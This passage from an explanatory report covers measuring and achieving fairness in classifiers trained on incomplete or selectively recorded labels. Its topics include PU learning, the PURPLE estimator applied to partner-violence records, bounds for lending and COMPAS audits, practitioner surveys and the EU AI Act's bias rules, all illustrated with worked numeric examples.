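| Data and training | F1 without | F1 with | Gap without | Gap with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, all at once | 0.640 | 0.643 | 0.070 | 0.038 |
| Wikipedia, online | 0.557 | 0.551 | 0.131 | 0.117 |
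| Chat, all at once | 0.489 | 0.471 | 0.314 | 0.208 |
| Chat, online | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.444 | 0.332 |
| News, all at once | 0.804 | 0.801 | 0.112 | 0.036 |
| News, online | 0.793 | 0.779 | 0.056 | 0.026 |

The penalty reduced the average gap in all 36 such comparisons, which covered three types of classifier and two PU methods, and the F1 score rose in 25 of them. Some of the reductions are small compared with the variation between runs. For Wikipedia, the online classifier with the penalty still had a larger gap than the classifier trained on all the data at once without it.

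Jung and Wang criticize FairPUL for assuming that positives are labeled at random, but the PU methods they use need the same assumption, as Kumagai and colleagues note about one of them. The assumption fails if, for example, users mainly report blatant insults. If the classifier flags 95% of those insults, the calculation above attributes 190 of the 230 flags to toxic posts and gives 40 false alarms instead of 80.

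### Reweighting the recorded labels

An early alternative to PU methods keeps the recorded labels but changes how much weight each person gets in training. Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, model the labeler as someone who tries to be accurate but is biased against a group. They assume that the true labels satisfy a chosen definition of fairness exactly, and that the recorded labels are as close to the true ones as the labeler's bias allows. They measure closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

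Under these assumptions, for demographic parity, the bias multiplies the odds of a positive label by the same factor for everyone in a group. Developers can reverse it by giving the group's recorded positives more weight and its recorded negatives less. To find the weights, they train a classifier, check how often it flags people in each group, raise the weight of positives in any group it flags too rarely, and retrain until the rates match. Jiang and Nachum prove that training with the right weights is equivalent to training on the true labels, except that some kinds of people become more or less common in the data. They also report that the method produces fairer classifiers than earlier methods on standard datasets. Since it doesn't change any recorded label, it avoids the possible legal objection that developers trained on falsified data.

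The weights don't exactly correct for labels that are missing at random. Suppose assessors record 60% of a group's positives. People with an 80% chance of being positive then have a 48% chance of a positive label, and people with a 20% chance have a 12% chance. Recovering the 80% requires multiplying the odds of a positive label by 4.3, but recovering the 20% requires multiplying them by only 1.8. With the larger factor, people with a 20% chance would appear to have a 37% chance. A threshold of 0.5 still separates the two kinds of people with either factor, so the decisions can be right even when the probabilities are wrong.

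A greater difficulty is the assumption that the true labels are fair. For demographic parity, this means both groups have the same base rate. If a disease really is more common in one group, the method treats the difference as bias and removes it. Equal opportunity doesn't require equal base rates, but checking it requires the true labels.

### Choosing a classifier without true labels

Developers have to choose between these methods and, for most of them, adjust settings such as the strength of a penalty. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (2025) criticizes the common practice of making these choices on validation data that include known negatives, which real PU data lack. "Fair" in the title refers to comparing algorithms on equal terms. The paper also identifies a problem with how researchers build test data. Many PU methods assume that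 the unlabeled data resemble the whole population, but removing the recorded positives lowers the proportion of positives in the data that remain. In the hospital example, 24% of all patients are ill, but only 11% of those without a label are (96 of 856). A method can therefore look worse than others just because the researchers prepared the data in a way that suits the others.

Developers would also like to know how much accuracy they must give up to reach a given level of fairness. Sharma, Koç and colleagues estimate the lowest possible error rate for each size of gap. Their estimate requires only each person's group and probability of being positive, not their features. If a classifier's error rate is well above this limit, a more accurate one with the same gap is possible. With PU data, the probabilities would have to be calculated as f/c, so an error in c would shift the estimated limit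 as well.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that, with selective labels, the data may determine only a range for a classifier's errors and for the best achievable combinations of accuracy and fairness. To judge whether a bank could have used a fairer classifier without losing accuracy, an auditor has to consider every possible repayment record for the refused applicants and apply each one to both classifiers. The auditor can't judge the bank's classifier as if the refused applicants would have repaid and the alternative as if the same people would have defaulted.

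## Can differences between groups be measured if the true labels are never seen?

Suppose an emergency department sees 1,000 women from each of two groups, and doctors record 120 in each group as victims of partner violence. Violence could be equally common in both groups, or it could be more common in group B but recognized less often there. The recorded rate is the base rate multiplied by the label frequency, and infinitely many pairs of values give the same product. More records of the same kind only make the estimate of that product more precise. Separating the two factors requires an extra assumption or better labels.

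### Estimating a ratio when both base rates are unknown

Shanmugam, Hou and Pierson (2024), in *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence*, present a method called PURPLE (Positive Unlabeled Relative PrevaLence Estimator). It estimates relative prevalence, which is one group's base rate divided by another's, without estimating either base rate. It makes three assumptions:

- No false positives: everyone with a positive label is truly positive.
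- Random labeling within groups: every true positive in group g has the same chance, c_g, of having a label.
- Same features, same risk: people with the same features are equally likely to be positive, whatever their group.

If there are no false positives, only a true positive can have a label. The chance that a person in group g with features x has one is therefore the chance of being positive times the chance that a positive gets a label. Both could in principle depend on the features and the group. Random labeling within groups makes the chance of getting a label c_g for every positive in the group. If the same features always mean the same risk, the chance of being positive depends only on x. This leaves

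P(S = 1 | x, g) = P(Y = 1 | x) × c_g

Doubling everyone's risk and halving both groups' label frequencies would leave the product of risk and label frequency unchanged, so neither can be determined from the records. But relative prevalence is the average of P(Y = 1 | x) in one group divided by its average in the other. Doubling everyone's risk doubles both averages, which leaves the ratio unchanged.

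In the emergency department, suppose every woman has either a head or neck injury or some other complaint:

| | Group A, women | Group A, recorded victims | Group B, women | Group B, recorded victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head or neck injury | 250 | 75 (30%) | 500 | 100 (20%) |
| Other complaint | 750 | 45 (6%) | 500 | 20 (4%) |
| All | 1,000 | 120 (12%) | 1,000 | 120 (12%) |

For either complaint, women in group A are 1.5 times as likely to have a record of violence. PURPLE assumes that their risk is the same as in group B, so the whole difference must come from the doctors, and c_A is 1.5 times c_B. Since the recorded totals are equal, the base rate must be 1.5 times as high in group B. Each row below would produce exactly these records:

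| Risk with head or neck injury, other complaint | c_A and c_B | Base rate, A | Base rate, B | B ÷ A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, 6% | 1 and 0.67 | 12% | 18% | 1.5 |
| 50%, 10% | 0.6 and 0.4 | 20% | 30% | 1.5 |
| 100%, 20% | 0.3 and 0.2 | 40% | 60% | 1.5 |

Real records contain thousands of diagnostic codes. PURPLE therefore fits a logistic regression for the risk and a constant for each group, chosen so that their product predicts the recorded labels as well as possible. It then averages the fitted risks in each group.

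PURPLE's estimated ratio comes entirely from differences in features between the groups. If both groups had the same mix of injuries, the estimate would be 1 regardless of what the doctors had recorded.

Relative prevalence can also help correct a fairness measure. In the clinic with two groups, the base rates are equal and the recorded rates are 8% and 5%, so the ratio of label frequencies, c_A/c_B, is 8/5, or 1.6. Measured precision was 50% in group A and 25% in group B, a ratio of 2. Because measured precision is true precision times the label frequency, the ratio of true precisions is 2/1.6, or 1.25. The true values of 62.5% and 50% have this ratio, but so do 75% and 60%, so the ratio alone does not determine the precision in either group.

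### Partner violence in emergency departments

Shanmugam and colleagues first tested PURPLE on simulated conditions, for which they knew the true ratio. They took the diagnostic codes from about 450,000 real visits to the Boston hospital in MIMIC-IV, chose some as symptoms, and used those to simulate who was ill. In one of the four settings, the symptoms were 100 codes for head, neck and facial injuries, and the condition affected 5.4% of visits by Black women and 5.7% of visits by white women. The researchers then hid labels at various rates. PURPLE stayed accurate in all four settings, while some earlier PU methods gave ratios more than four times too high. But the researchers built the simulations to satisfy PURPLE's assumptions, so the results don't show whether those assumptions hold in real hospitals.

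The researchers then studied partner violence using real records of emergency visits by adult women, with 293,297 visits to the Boston hospital and 15.4 million from a US-wide sample for 2019. A visit counted as a recorded positive if it had a code such as battering by a partner. They left out men because the symptoms of partner violence in men are less well understood, and minors because the same injuries could indicate child abuse. The table gives each group's estimated base rate divided by the rate among all other patients, with the standard deviation over five random splits of the data.

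| Group | US-wide sample | Boston hospital |
|---|---|---|
| On Medicaid | 2.44 ± 0.07 | 2.65 ± 0.31 |
| On Medicare | 0.37 ± 0.01 | 0.38 ± 0.04 |
| Not legally married | – | 1.48 ± 0.21 |
| White | 0.82 ± 0.02 | similar direction, imprecise |
| Central county of a large metropolitan area | 1.18 ± 0.02 | – |
| Poorest quarter of zip codes | 1.16 ± 0.02 | – |
| Richest quarter of zip codes | 0.87 ± 0.03 | – |

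The correction mattered most for income. Recorded diagnoses alone showed no consistent relation between income and partner violence, but PURPLE estimated that violence becomes less common as income rises, which agrees with earlier research. The researchers infer that doctors are less likely to diagnose partner violence in poorer women.

The insurance figures need more care because the Boston data identified only patients on Medicaid, the public program for people with low incomes, and Medicare, which mainly covers people aged 65 and over. The two Boston figures are therefore the same comparison in opposite directions (1/2.65 is 0.38). This is also largely a comparison of younger and older women, and the researchers acknowledge that the chance of partner violence given the same symptoms depends on age. For example, an 80-year-old with a head injury is more likely to have had a fall. None of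 the results cover women who never go to an emergency department.

Shanmugam and Pierson also used PURPLE outside medicine, on 400,000 comments from news websites. They estimated that toxic speech was most common in comments that mentioned transgender, Black, Muslim or gay people.

### What PURPLE's checks can't detect

PURPLE has two checks, and the partner-violence models passed both. One compares its predictions with those of a model that can weight symptoms differently in each group. In the example, the recorded rate in group A was 1.5 times the rate in group B for both kinds of complaint. If the ratio had been 1.5 for head injuries and 3 for other complaints, no pair of label frequencies could have explained the records, and the more flexible model would have predicted better. The other check tests whether PURPLE's predicted chances of a diagnosis are calibrated in every group.

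Both checks miss any error that affects the records in the same way as a difference in label frequency. Suppose the risks are 50% and 10% in group B but 75% and 15% in group A, and doctors record 40% of victims in both groups. The records are the same as before, so the checks pass and PURPLE again reports a ratio of 1.5, even though the true base rate is 30% in both groups.

The checks also can't detect that doctors recognize obvious cases more often if they do so equally in both groups. If the risks are 50% and 10% in both groups, but doctors are twice as likely to recognize violence in women with head or neck injuries, PURPLE's ratio rises from 1.5 to 1.69. In the PURPLE paper's simulations of this kind of bias, the errors were small.

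For one plausible violation, Shanmugam and colleagues prove that PURPLE gives a lower bound. Suppose the group with the higher base rate also has a higher risk given the same symptoms, by a constant factor α. Women, for example, are more often victims of partner violence than men, and the same injuries may be more likely to result from it in women. PURPLE attributes this factor to better diagnosis, so

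PURPLE's ratio = true ratio/α

If the true ratio is 3 and α is 1.5, PURPLE's estimate is 2. This lower bound identifies the more affected group correctly only if α is smaller than the true ratio. Suppose the risks are 90% and 18% in group A and 50% and 10% in group B, and the base rates are 36% and 30%. Violence is then 1.2 times as common in group A. But α is 1.8, so PURPLE's ratio for A to B is 1.2/1.8, or 0.67, which wrongly suggests that violence is more common in group B. The researchers conclude that policymakers can be confident when PURPLE's estimate shows that a group is disproportionately affected, but this example shows that the estimate can be wrong about which group that is.

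### Reporting a range

An analyst can report every value that the missing labels allow, instead of making assumptions strong enough to give one answer. For example, a bank accepted 50 of 100 applicants from group A and 10 of 100 from group B, and 40 of those accepted from group A and 8 from group B repaid. If all the refused applicants in group A would have repaid, the bank's true positive rate for that group is 40/90, or 44%. If none would have, it is 100%. For group B the range is 8% to 100%, so the records can't show which group has the lower rate.

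A modest assumption makes these ranges much narrower. In both groups, 80% of accepted applicants repaid. Suppose that between 40% and 80% of refused applicants in each group would have repaid, which is at least half the rate for accepted applicants but no higher than it. Then 20 to 40 of the refused applicants in group A would have repaid, and 36 to 72 in group B. The true positive rate is therefore 50% to 67% in group A and 10% to 18% in group B. Under this assumption, the bank misses a larger share of good applicants in group B than in group A.

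*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) develops this approach for selective labels. Its method allows for decision-makers using information that isn't in the data, but limits how much that information can matter. For example, an analyst may assume that refused applicants are at most Γ times as likely to default as accepted applicants with the same recorded features. When Γ is 1, the recorded features explain everything relevant about who was accepted. A larger Γ gives a wider range.

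Sometimes the data themselves can supply the limits. Suppose a bank assigns applications to its officers at random. A strict officer approves 50 of 100 applicants, and 5 default. A lenient officer approves 90 of 100, and 12 default. If the lenient officer had approved the other 10 as well, between 12 and 22 of the 100 would have defaulted. Random assignment makes the two sets of applicants alike except for chance, so between 7 and 17 of the 50 people the strict officer refused would have defaulted. Defaults on other loans can provide limits in a similar way.

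Rambachan and colleagues applied their method to personal loan applications at a large Australian bank, which had funded about a third of them. Among funded applications, a credit score's mean squared error was 24% higher for people with below-median incomes than for those above the median. The ranges for the two income groups did not overlap until Γ reached 1.69. The score could therefore be equally accurate for both groups only if unfunded applicants were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar funded ones.

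The same score ranked applicants almost equally well in both income groups. Among funded applications, the AUC was 0.616 for the lower-income group and 0.603 for the higher-income group. With Γ at 1.25, the AUC ranges were already 0.581 to 0.654 for the lower-income group and 0.567 to 0.653 for the higher-income group.

The choice of Γ can also affect who gets a loan. The researchers trained a more cautious score, which assumed that unfunded applicants might be twice as likely to default. If the bank funded only the third of applicants with the lowest predicted risk, switching to this score would change the decision for 10.1% of all applications.

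### When one classifier is better whatever the missing labels are

A range can still be enough to choose between two classifiers. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* considers whether an alternative classifier could be more accurate for both groups without widening the gap in demographic parity. A similar question arises in US employment law, where a selection procedure that disadvantages a protected group can be unlawful if a less discriminatory one would serve the employer's legitimate interests.

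The paper proves that an auditor needs to examine only one way of filling in the missing labels, which assumes the current algorithm would have been right about all of them. If an alternative is better even then, it is better whatever the missing labels are.

Suppose a bank's algorithm refuses everyone with a low credit score, and that two equally large groups each have 100 such applicants. In each group, the bank knows the outcomes for 80 of the 100, because it was once more lenient, and 60 of those 80 repaid. In the best case for the current algorithm, the other 20 would all have defaulted. Even then, refusing all 100 produces 60 errors and accepting them produces 40, so accepting them is more accurate for both groups. It also raises both acceptance rates equally. If the bank instead knew only 60 outcomes in each group, and 45 of those people had repaid, the best case would give 45 errors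 for refusing everyone and 55 for accepting everyone. An auditor then couldn't rule out that the current algorithm is more accurate.

This test makes no assumption about why labels are missing, but it needs some recorded positives and negatives among every kind of applicant. It also requires a yes-or-no outcome and covers only one definition of fairness, demographic parity.

If the recorded features explain who gets a label, and everyone has some chance of getting one, the paper's method can instead identify the exact tradeoff between accuracy and fairness. A lender that approves applicants at random, with known probabilities based on their features, meets these conditions. A lender that also uses impressions from interviews may not meet them. The October 2026 draft does not apply the method to real records, and the software is still in development.

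### Evaluating a model before a new hospital uses it

A hospital may want a single estimate of how often a model will be wrong about its own patients. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, show how to calculate one when the hospital has no outcome labels and the model was trained at another hospital, where doctors tested only some patients. They assume that recorded features explain who was tested and that every kind of patient had some chance of a test. They also assume that patients with the same features have the same risk in both hospitals, and that the two hospitals' patients are not too different.

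The method is called "doubly robust" because it uses two models, and its estimate can still be correct if one of them is wrong. Suppose the first hospital has 100 older and 100 younger patients. Doctors tested 20 of the older patients and 80 of the younger ones, and the classifier was wrong about 8 people in each tested group. Its error rate among all tested patients is 16%, but it was wrong about 40% of the older ones and 10% of the younger ones. If the assumptions hold, its error rate among all 200 patients is therefore 25%.

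One way to get 25% is to predict the chance of an error from a patient's age and average the predictions over all patients. Another is to weight each tested patient by one over their chance of being tested, which is 5 for older patients and 1.25 for younger ones. Doubly robust evaluation averages the predictions, then adds a weighted correction for the difference between predicted and actual errors.

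If the predicted error rate for older patients is mistakenly 20%, the average prediction is 15%. But doctors' tests found 8 errors among older patients, 4 more than predicted. With a weight of 5, those 4 extra errors count as 20 among 200 patients, which brings the estimate back to 25%. If the predictions are right and the weights are wrong, there is nothing to correct, and the estimate is still 25%. For a new hospital with three older patients for every younger one, the estimate would be 32.5%.

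Ulichney and Coston tested the method on intensive-care records from several US hospitals. When they simulated the outcomes, so that they knew the true error, their estimate had the least bias at all three hospitals whose patients differed from those at the original hospital. With real laboratory results for a blood marker of heart problems, correcting only for missing tests gave a significantly lower estimate of the error at two of the three hospitals than also correcting for the difference in patients. They couldn't check which estimate was right because nobody knows the results for untested patients.

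In simulations with an unrecorded factor that affected both testing and outcomes, every method became more biased as the factor grew stronger. The electrocardiogram study had such factors. A confidence interval for the doubly robust estimate doesn't account for this kind of error, but a range based on Γ can. The hospital results also pool all patients, so to assess fairness, an auditor would have to repeat the analysis for each group.

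### How much label error would overturn a finding?

An analyst can also start from a finding and calculate how many labels would have to be wrong to overturn it. Fogliato and colleagues, who did this for the calibration of COMPAS, also give limits for error rates. Suppose a group has r recorded positives, the classifier flags t of them, and h more positives have no record. The true positive rate is lowest if the classifier flagged none of the h and highest if it flagged them all:

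t/(r + h) ≤ true positive rate ≤ (t + h)/(r + h)

In the clinic's group B, doctors have diagnosed 50 people, and the classifier flags 30 of them and 120 people in all. The limits depend on how many ill people doctors have missed:

| Undiagnosed ill people in group B | True positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 25% |
| 10 | 50%–67% | 25%–33% |
| 30 | 38%–75% | 25%–50% |
| 50 | 30%–80% | 25%–67% |

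The classifier flags 75% of diagnosed patients in group A and 60% in group B. If 75% is the correct true positive rate for group A, 30 undiagnosed patients in group B could be enough to eliminate the gap, but only if the classifier flags all 30. If it is no better at finding undiagnosed patients than diagnosed ones, the true positive rate in group B can't exceed 60%, however many patients doctors have missed.

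Without such an assumption, the limits can be too wide to be useful. In the COMPAS data, if 12% of white defendants had reoffended without being arrested, the AUC for white defendants could be anywhere from 0.51, which is almost chance, to 0.84. COMPAS passed a common calibration test based on logistic regression on the recorded data, but could fail if 4% of white defendants were unrecorded reoffenders. If the share were 7%, it might fail whatever those reoffenders' scores were. The researchers' own risk score for Pennsylvania failed the test, but could pass if the share were between 3% and 13%.

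*The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) reproduces the limits found by Fogliato and colleagues, using a general computational method that makes it easy to try different assumptions. It warns that a sensitivity analysis with unrealistic assumptions can give a false sense of security.

### Collecting better labels

Random testing can replace many of these assumptions with data. A specialist at the clinic examines everyone the classifier flags, so the clinic will soon learn the classifier's true precision. In group B, 60 of the 120 flagged people turn out to be ill. But the clinic still doesn't know how many ill people the classifier missed. Doctors have already diagnosed 20 of the people it didn't flag, and any number of the other 860 could be ill. The true positive rate could therefore be anywhere from 6% (60/940) to 75% (60/80).

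Suppose the clinic tests 300 of those 860 people at random and finds that 7 are ill. A 95% confidence interval for the share who are ill runs from about 1.1% to 4.7%, or 10 to 41 of the 860. This puts the true positive rate between about 50% and 67%. The calculation doesn't depend on why doctors missed these patients, but it requires that the people chosen take the test. If ill people are more likely to decline, the labels are selective again.

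A lender can get similar information by approving a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, though this will lead to some extra defaults. A benefits office can investigate people at random to find out how much fraud it misses in each group. But if 2% of people commit fraud, 49 of every 50 random investigations will burden an innocent person.

Experts can also relabel a random sample of existing files. This requires no new tests and can show whether the original doctors or moderators overlooked evidence in some groups more than in others. But experts can't find a disease if nobody recorded its symptoms, and they may share the original labelers' biases.

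For crime or partner violence, researchers can ask people directly, as the Bogotá survey did for crime. *Can men's violence reporting behavior be improved?* notes that women's own reports of partner violence tend to be more reliable than police or hospital records. But some women still don't disclose it because they fear being abandoned or losing custody of their children. In a face-to-face survey of 10,009 women in Burkina Faso, only 0.78% reported severe physical violence and 11.24% less severe violence. According to *Nothing but the truth*, such figures are likely far too low.

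A "list experiment" lets people answer without revealing their own experience. Half the women get a list of harmless statements, and the other half get the same list plus a statement about partner violence. Each woman says only how many statements are true for her. If the average is 2.1 in the first half and 2.3 in the second, about 20% of women have experienced partner violence. This privacy makes the estimate less precise. With 500 women in each half and a standard deviation of 1 in their answers, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points, compared with 2.5 if all 1,000 were asked directly.

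Surveys like these can estimate a group's base rate, and therefore its label frequency, but an anonymous survey can't show which individuals a classifier missed. Even a survey that misses many victims can help check PURPLE. If half the victims in each group conceal the violence, true rates of 20% and 30% appear as 10% and 15%, and the ratio between them is still 1.5.

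## How do practitioners decide what counts as fair?

Even a team with perfect labels has to choose which rates should be equal across groups. Many teams never make this choice explicitly. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, December 2025) reports on interviews with 26 people who build or manage AI systems, with projects in 23 countries. At most three of the 26 used metrics designed to measure fairness.

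### What 26 practitioners reported

When asked what fairness meant, 12 of the 26 practitioners described properties of the data, such as balance between classes. Ten described how a model should behave, such as not letting gender affect its decisions, and four described ethical duties such as transparency. Some at first confused fairness with accuracy. One said a model for COVID-19 data was fair if its accuracy exceeded 80%. The researchers explained the term to people who didn't know it, so their later answers may show more awareness of fairness than they had at work.

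| How practitioners checked fairness | Number |
|---|---|
| Fairness metrics, such as demographic parity or equalized odds | 3 |
| General performance measures, such as accuracy or the F1 score | 11 |
| No metric, or only informal checks | 12 |

Another table in the same paper gives 2, 16 and 8. On either count, about nine in ten used no fairness metric, but it is unclear how many measured nothing. General performance measures are a poor substitute for fairness metrics because they usually pool all groups. The informal checks included sending a chatbot the same query twice, once as a Christian and once as a Muslim, and calling the chatbot fair if the answers matched.

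Sixteen of the 26 practitioners left fairness out of their decisions when it competed with performance, usability or deadlines. Six treated it as negotiable. Four treated it as a core value, and some of them would extend a deadline for it. One developer said there had been no trade-off to make because nobody had asked for fairness. Ten practitioners said their organizations had no official record of fairness requirements.

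Eight practitioners named imbalanced or mislabeled data as an early concern, and a common remedy was to balance the data. Balancing can improve training, as Blum and Stangl showed for reweighting, but it doesn't identify missing positives. A test on the same records would therefore be as misleading as before.

The study had only 26 participants, so the percentages could be quite different in the industry as a whole. Some participants worked on wireless communication or remote sensing, where groups of people may matter little. One had turned fairness into a requirement that a model predict traffic consistently on all types of road. The researchers found no clear differences by role, seniority or region. They did not compare systems by how much harm they could do, which matters because a missing fairness metric is more worrying in a bank than in a traffic model.

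### Fairness toolkits in use

*Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein, Vaughan and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with 35 practitioners from 25 product teams at 10 major companies, and a survey of 267 more. Most interviewees considered data collection the most important place to intervene, whereas researchers at the time mostly took the training data as given and tried to correct the model. Interviewees often struggled to apply existing methods, partly because these require each person's sex or ethnicity, which companies often knew only at a coarser level. Teams also had trouble anticipating which groups a product might harm.

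Companies such as IBM and Microsoft released free toolkits to make fairness methods easier to use. In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) watched 11 practitioners try IBM's AI Fairness 360 and Microsoft's Fairlearn for the first time. At the time, AI Fairness 360 offered more than 71 metrics and nine algorithms for reducing bias. The participants, who had all met fairness problems at work, were asked to predict which Portuguese secondary-school students needed tutoring, using about 650 records.

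Most participants copied code from the toolkits' examples, and only one tried to reason about what the choice of metric or sensitive features implied. Seven had planned to predict a number, but five switched to a yes-or-no prediction because the toolkits supported it better. Such a prediction requires a cut-off, such as a grade below which a student counts as needing help. The software therefore influenced how participants defined a positive.

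Nine of the 11 assumed that sex was a sensitive feature. Seven of those nine tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring sensitive features, and none of the seven considered whether other features might reveal the same information. A team that deletes a sensitive feature from its files can't compare the groups' error rates or correct for their different label frequencies.

The short sessions may have encouraged copying, but participants said they would work the same way in their jobs. In an accompanying survey, 14 of 24 respondents said they would look for the fastest solution to a fairness problem. Of 31 respondents, 5 said their organization had a defined process for dealing with fairness, 15 said it had none and 11 weren't sure.

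The metrics a tool displays can also change people's judgment. In *Fairness Evaluation in Text Classification*, Ashktorab, Hoover and colleagues (2023) asked 24 practitioners to choose one of three classifiers for detecting toxic comments. Participants first saw overall accuracy, then accuracy on comments that mentioned particular minorities, and finally whether a classifier changed its decision when one word changed, for example from "young" to "gay". Their views on which classifiers were fair depended on the metrics they saw.

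Recent work suggests that choosing a metric has not become much more systematic. *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026) finds that practitioners have no clear guidelines and often choose based on legal requirements or their organization's habits. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes the standard practice as picking one metric, computing it once on test data and comparing it with a fixed threshold. A common threshold is the "four-fifths rule" from US employment guidelines, under which one group's rate of favorable decisions should be at least 80% of another's.

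Practitioners now have ready-made software and many named metrics, but many still report unclear definitions, poor data and pressure to meet deadlines. We can't tell from these studies whether awareness of fairness has risen or fallen, because they recruited participants differently. Holstein and colleagues contacted teams whose products the press had criticized as unfair, among others, while Boufaied and colleagues did not mention fairness in their invitations. Boufaied's participants would probably have known less about fairness than Holstein's even if nothing had changed in the industry.

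### Why the definitions conflict

A team can't avoid choosing by asking for every kind of fairness at once. Take a group in which a share p of people are truly positive, and write TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates. The classifier flags p × TPR of the group correctly and (1 − p) × FPR wrongly. The ratio of false alarms to positives found is therefore

(1 − precision)/precision = [(1 − p) × FPR]/(p × TPR)

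Multiplying both sides by TPR × p/(1 − p) gives Chouldechova's equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × TPR

If two groups have the same precision and true positive rate, the last two factors are the same for both. Their false positive rates can then be equal only if p is equal too, apart from two extreme cases.

In the clinic's group A, 10% of people are ill, and the classifier has a true positive rate of 75%, a precision of 62.5% and a false positive rate of 5%. Suppose 20% of people in group B are ill. A classifier can match group A on any two of the three rates, but the third will differ. The last two columns give the number of people per 1,000 in group B.

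| Rates that match group A | TPR | Precision | FPR | Ill people missed | Healthy people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR and precision | 75% | 62.5% | 11.3% | 50 | 90 |
| TPR and FPR | 75% | 78.9% | 5% | 50 | 40 |
| Precision and FPR | 33.3% | 62.5% | 5% | 133 | 40 |

The equation only shows which combinations of rates are arithmetically possible. Whether developers can build a classifier with those rates depends on how well the features identify ill people.

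The first extreme case is a classifier that never raises a false alarm. Precision is then 100% and the false positive rate is zero in both groups, and the true positive rates can match as well. This happens with a perfect classifier, and also with one that flags only the most obvious 30% of actual positives in each group. In the second extreme case, the classifier finds no positives, for example because it flags nobody. Flagging everyone does not equalize precision, because precision would then equal the base rate, which is 10% in group A and 20% in group B.

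Demographic parity conflicts with equalized odds for a similar reason. The classifier in the second row satisfies equalized odds, but it flags 12% of group A and 19% of group B. Group A's rate is 63% of group B's, so if a flag brings treatment, the classifier fails the four-fifths rule, which requires at least 80%.

The conflict is slight when base rates are close. If 11% of group B were ill instead of 20%, a classifier with the same true positive rate and precision in both groups would have a false positive rate of 5.6% in group B and 5% in group A. A team that accepts small gaps could approximately satisfy all three definitions.

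### When nobody knows the base rates

When labels are missing, a team doesn't know the true base rate in each group, so it may not know whether its definitions of fairness conflict. The clinic's file shows the disease in 8% of group A and 5% of group B, although 10% of people are ill in both. Suppose the developers build a classifier that has the same true error rates in group B as in group A. Measured against the file, its precision is 50% in group A and 31% in group B, and its false positive rates are 6.5% and 8.7%. The developers might conclude that different base rates force them to give up one definition, even though the classifier satisfies all of them when measured against who is actually ill.

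Missing labels can also hide a real conflict. In the next example, doctors have diagnosed 80 people in each group of 1,000. Those 80 are 80% of the ill people in group A but only 40% of those in group B. As before, the classifier is equally likely to find an ill person whether or not they have been diagnosed.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed | 80 | 80 |
| Diagnosed and flagged | 60 | 60 |
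| All flagged | 200 | 200 |
| Truly ill | 100 | 200 |
| Truly ill and flagged | 75 | 150 |
| Healthy and flagged | 125 | 50 |

The classifier has the same true positive rate, false positive rate and precision in both groups when these are calculated from the recorded labels. It also satisfies demographic parity. But when people's actual health is used instead, precision is 37.5% in group A and 75% in group B, and the classifier flags 13.9% of healthy people in group A compared with 6.3% in group B.

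The same problem arises with the COMPAS data. Boufaied and colleagues cite COMPAS as a case where equal precision for Black and white defendants rules out equal error rates. That follows if the two groups reoffend at different rates, but the data include only rearrests. If 12% of white defendants had reoffended without being arrested, as in a scenario that Fogliato and colleagues examined, the two groups would have reoffended at the same rate, and equal precision would no longer rule out equal error rates.

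A team can tell whether definitions conflict from the ratio of the base rates alone, which PURPLE can estimate if its assumptions hold. The size of the conflict depends on the base rates themselves. In the partner-violence example, the records were consistent with base rates of either 12% in group A and 18% in group B, or 40% and 60%, a ratio of 1.5 in both cases. If the groups had equal true positive rates and precision, the false positive rate in group B would be 1.6 times that in group A in the first case and 2.25 times in the second.

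### What EU law requires

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to look for bias in their data, but it doesn't specify a fairness metric or how large a gap between groups may be. High-risk systems include many used in education, employment, law enforcement and access to essential services. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires providers to examine the data for biases that are likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce these biases.

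Several of the duties apply to missing labels. Providers must address how they collected and labeled the data, what they assume the data measure, and any gaps that prevent them from complying with the Act. The data must be as complete and error-free as possible for their purpose. The article emphasizes systems whose outputs influence their future inputs, as when crime predictions determine where police look for crime. Under this wording, a provider that counts everyone never investigated as innocent would need to state that assumption and address the gap.

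These duties do not apply yet. Many of the high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, citing delays in preparing technical standards, among other reasons. According to the law firm DLA Piper, the rules now apply from December 2, 2027, to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment and law enforcement. For AI systems in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, they apply from August 2, 2028. The standards are meant to give providers technical ways to comply, so they could be more specific than the article.

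The amended Act also addresses the shortage of demographic data that Holstein and colleagues described. Its new Article 4a allows providers to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* that they may do so only if anonymized or synthetic data would not be enough.

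### Making a defensible choice

A team can start with what happens to the people the classifier flags. If a flag brings tutoring or treatment, the people harmed are mainly those who need help and don't get it, so the team should compare true positive rates. If help is limited, false alarms matter too, because they use up places that others need. If a flag brings a fraud investigation, the main harm falls on innocent people, and the false positive rate is their chance of being investigated.

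Precision is the share of investigations that find fraud, which matters to a manager with a limited budget. If the patients in the earlier table with a 20% base rate were fraud suspects, the classifier in the first row would have the same precision in both groups. Precision alone would not show that innocent people in group B were more than twice as likely to be investigated as those in group A.

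Next, the team has to ask where the labels came from, because they may not let it measure the rate it wants to compare. For example, a benefits office that cares about false positive rates may have records that label people whose fraud went undetected as innocent.

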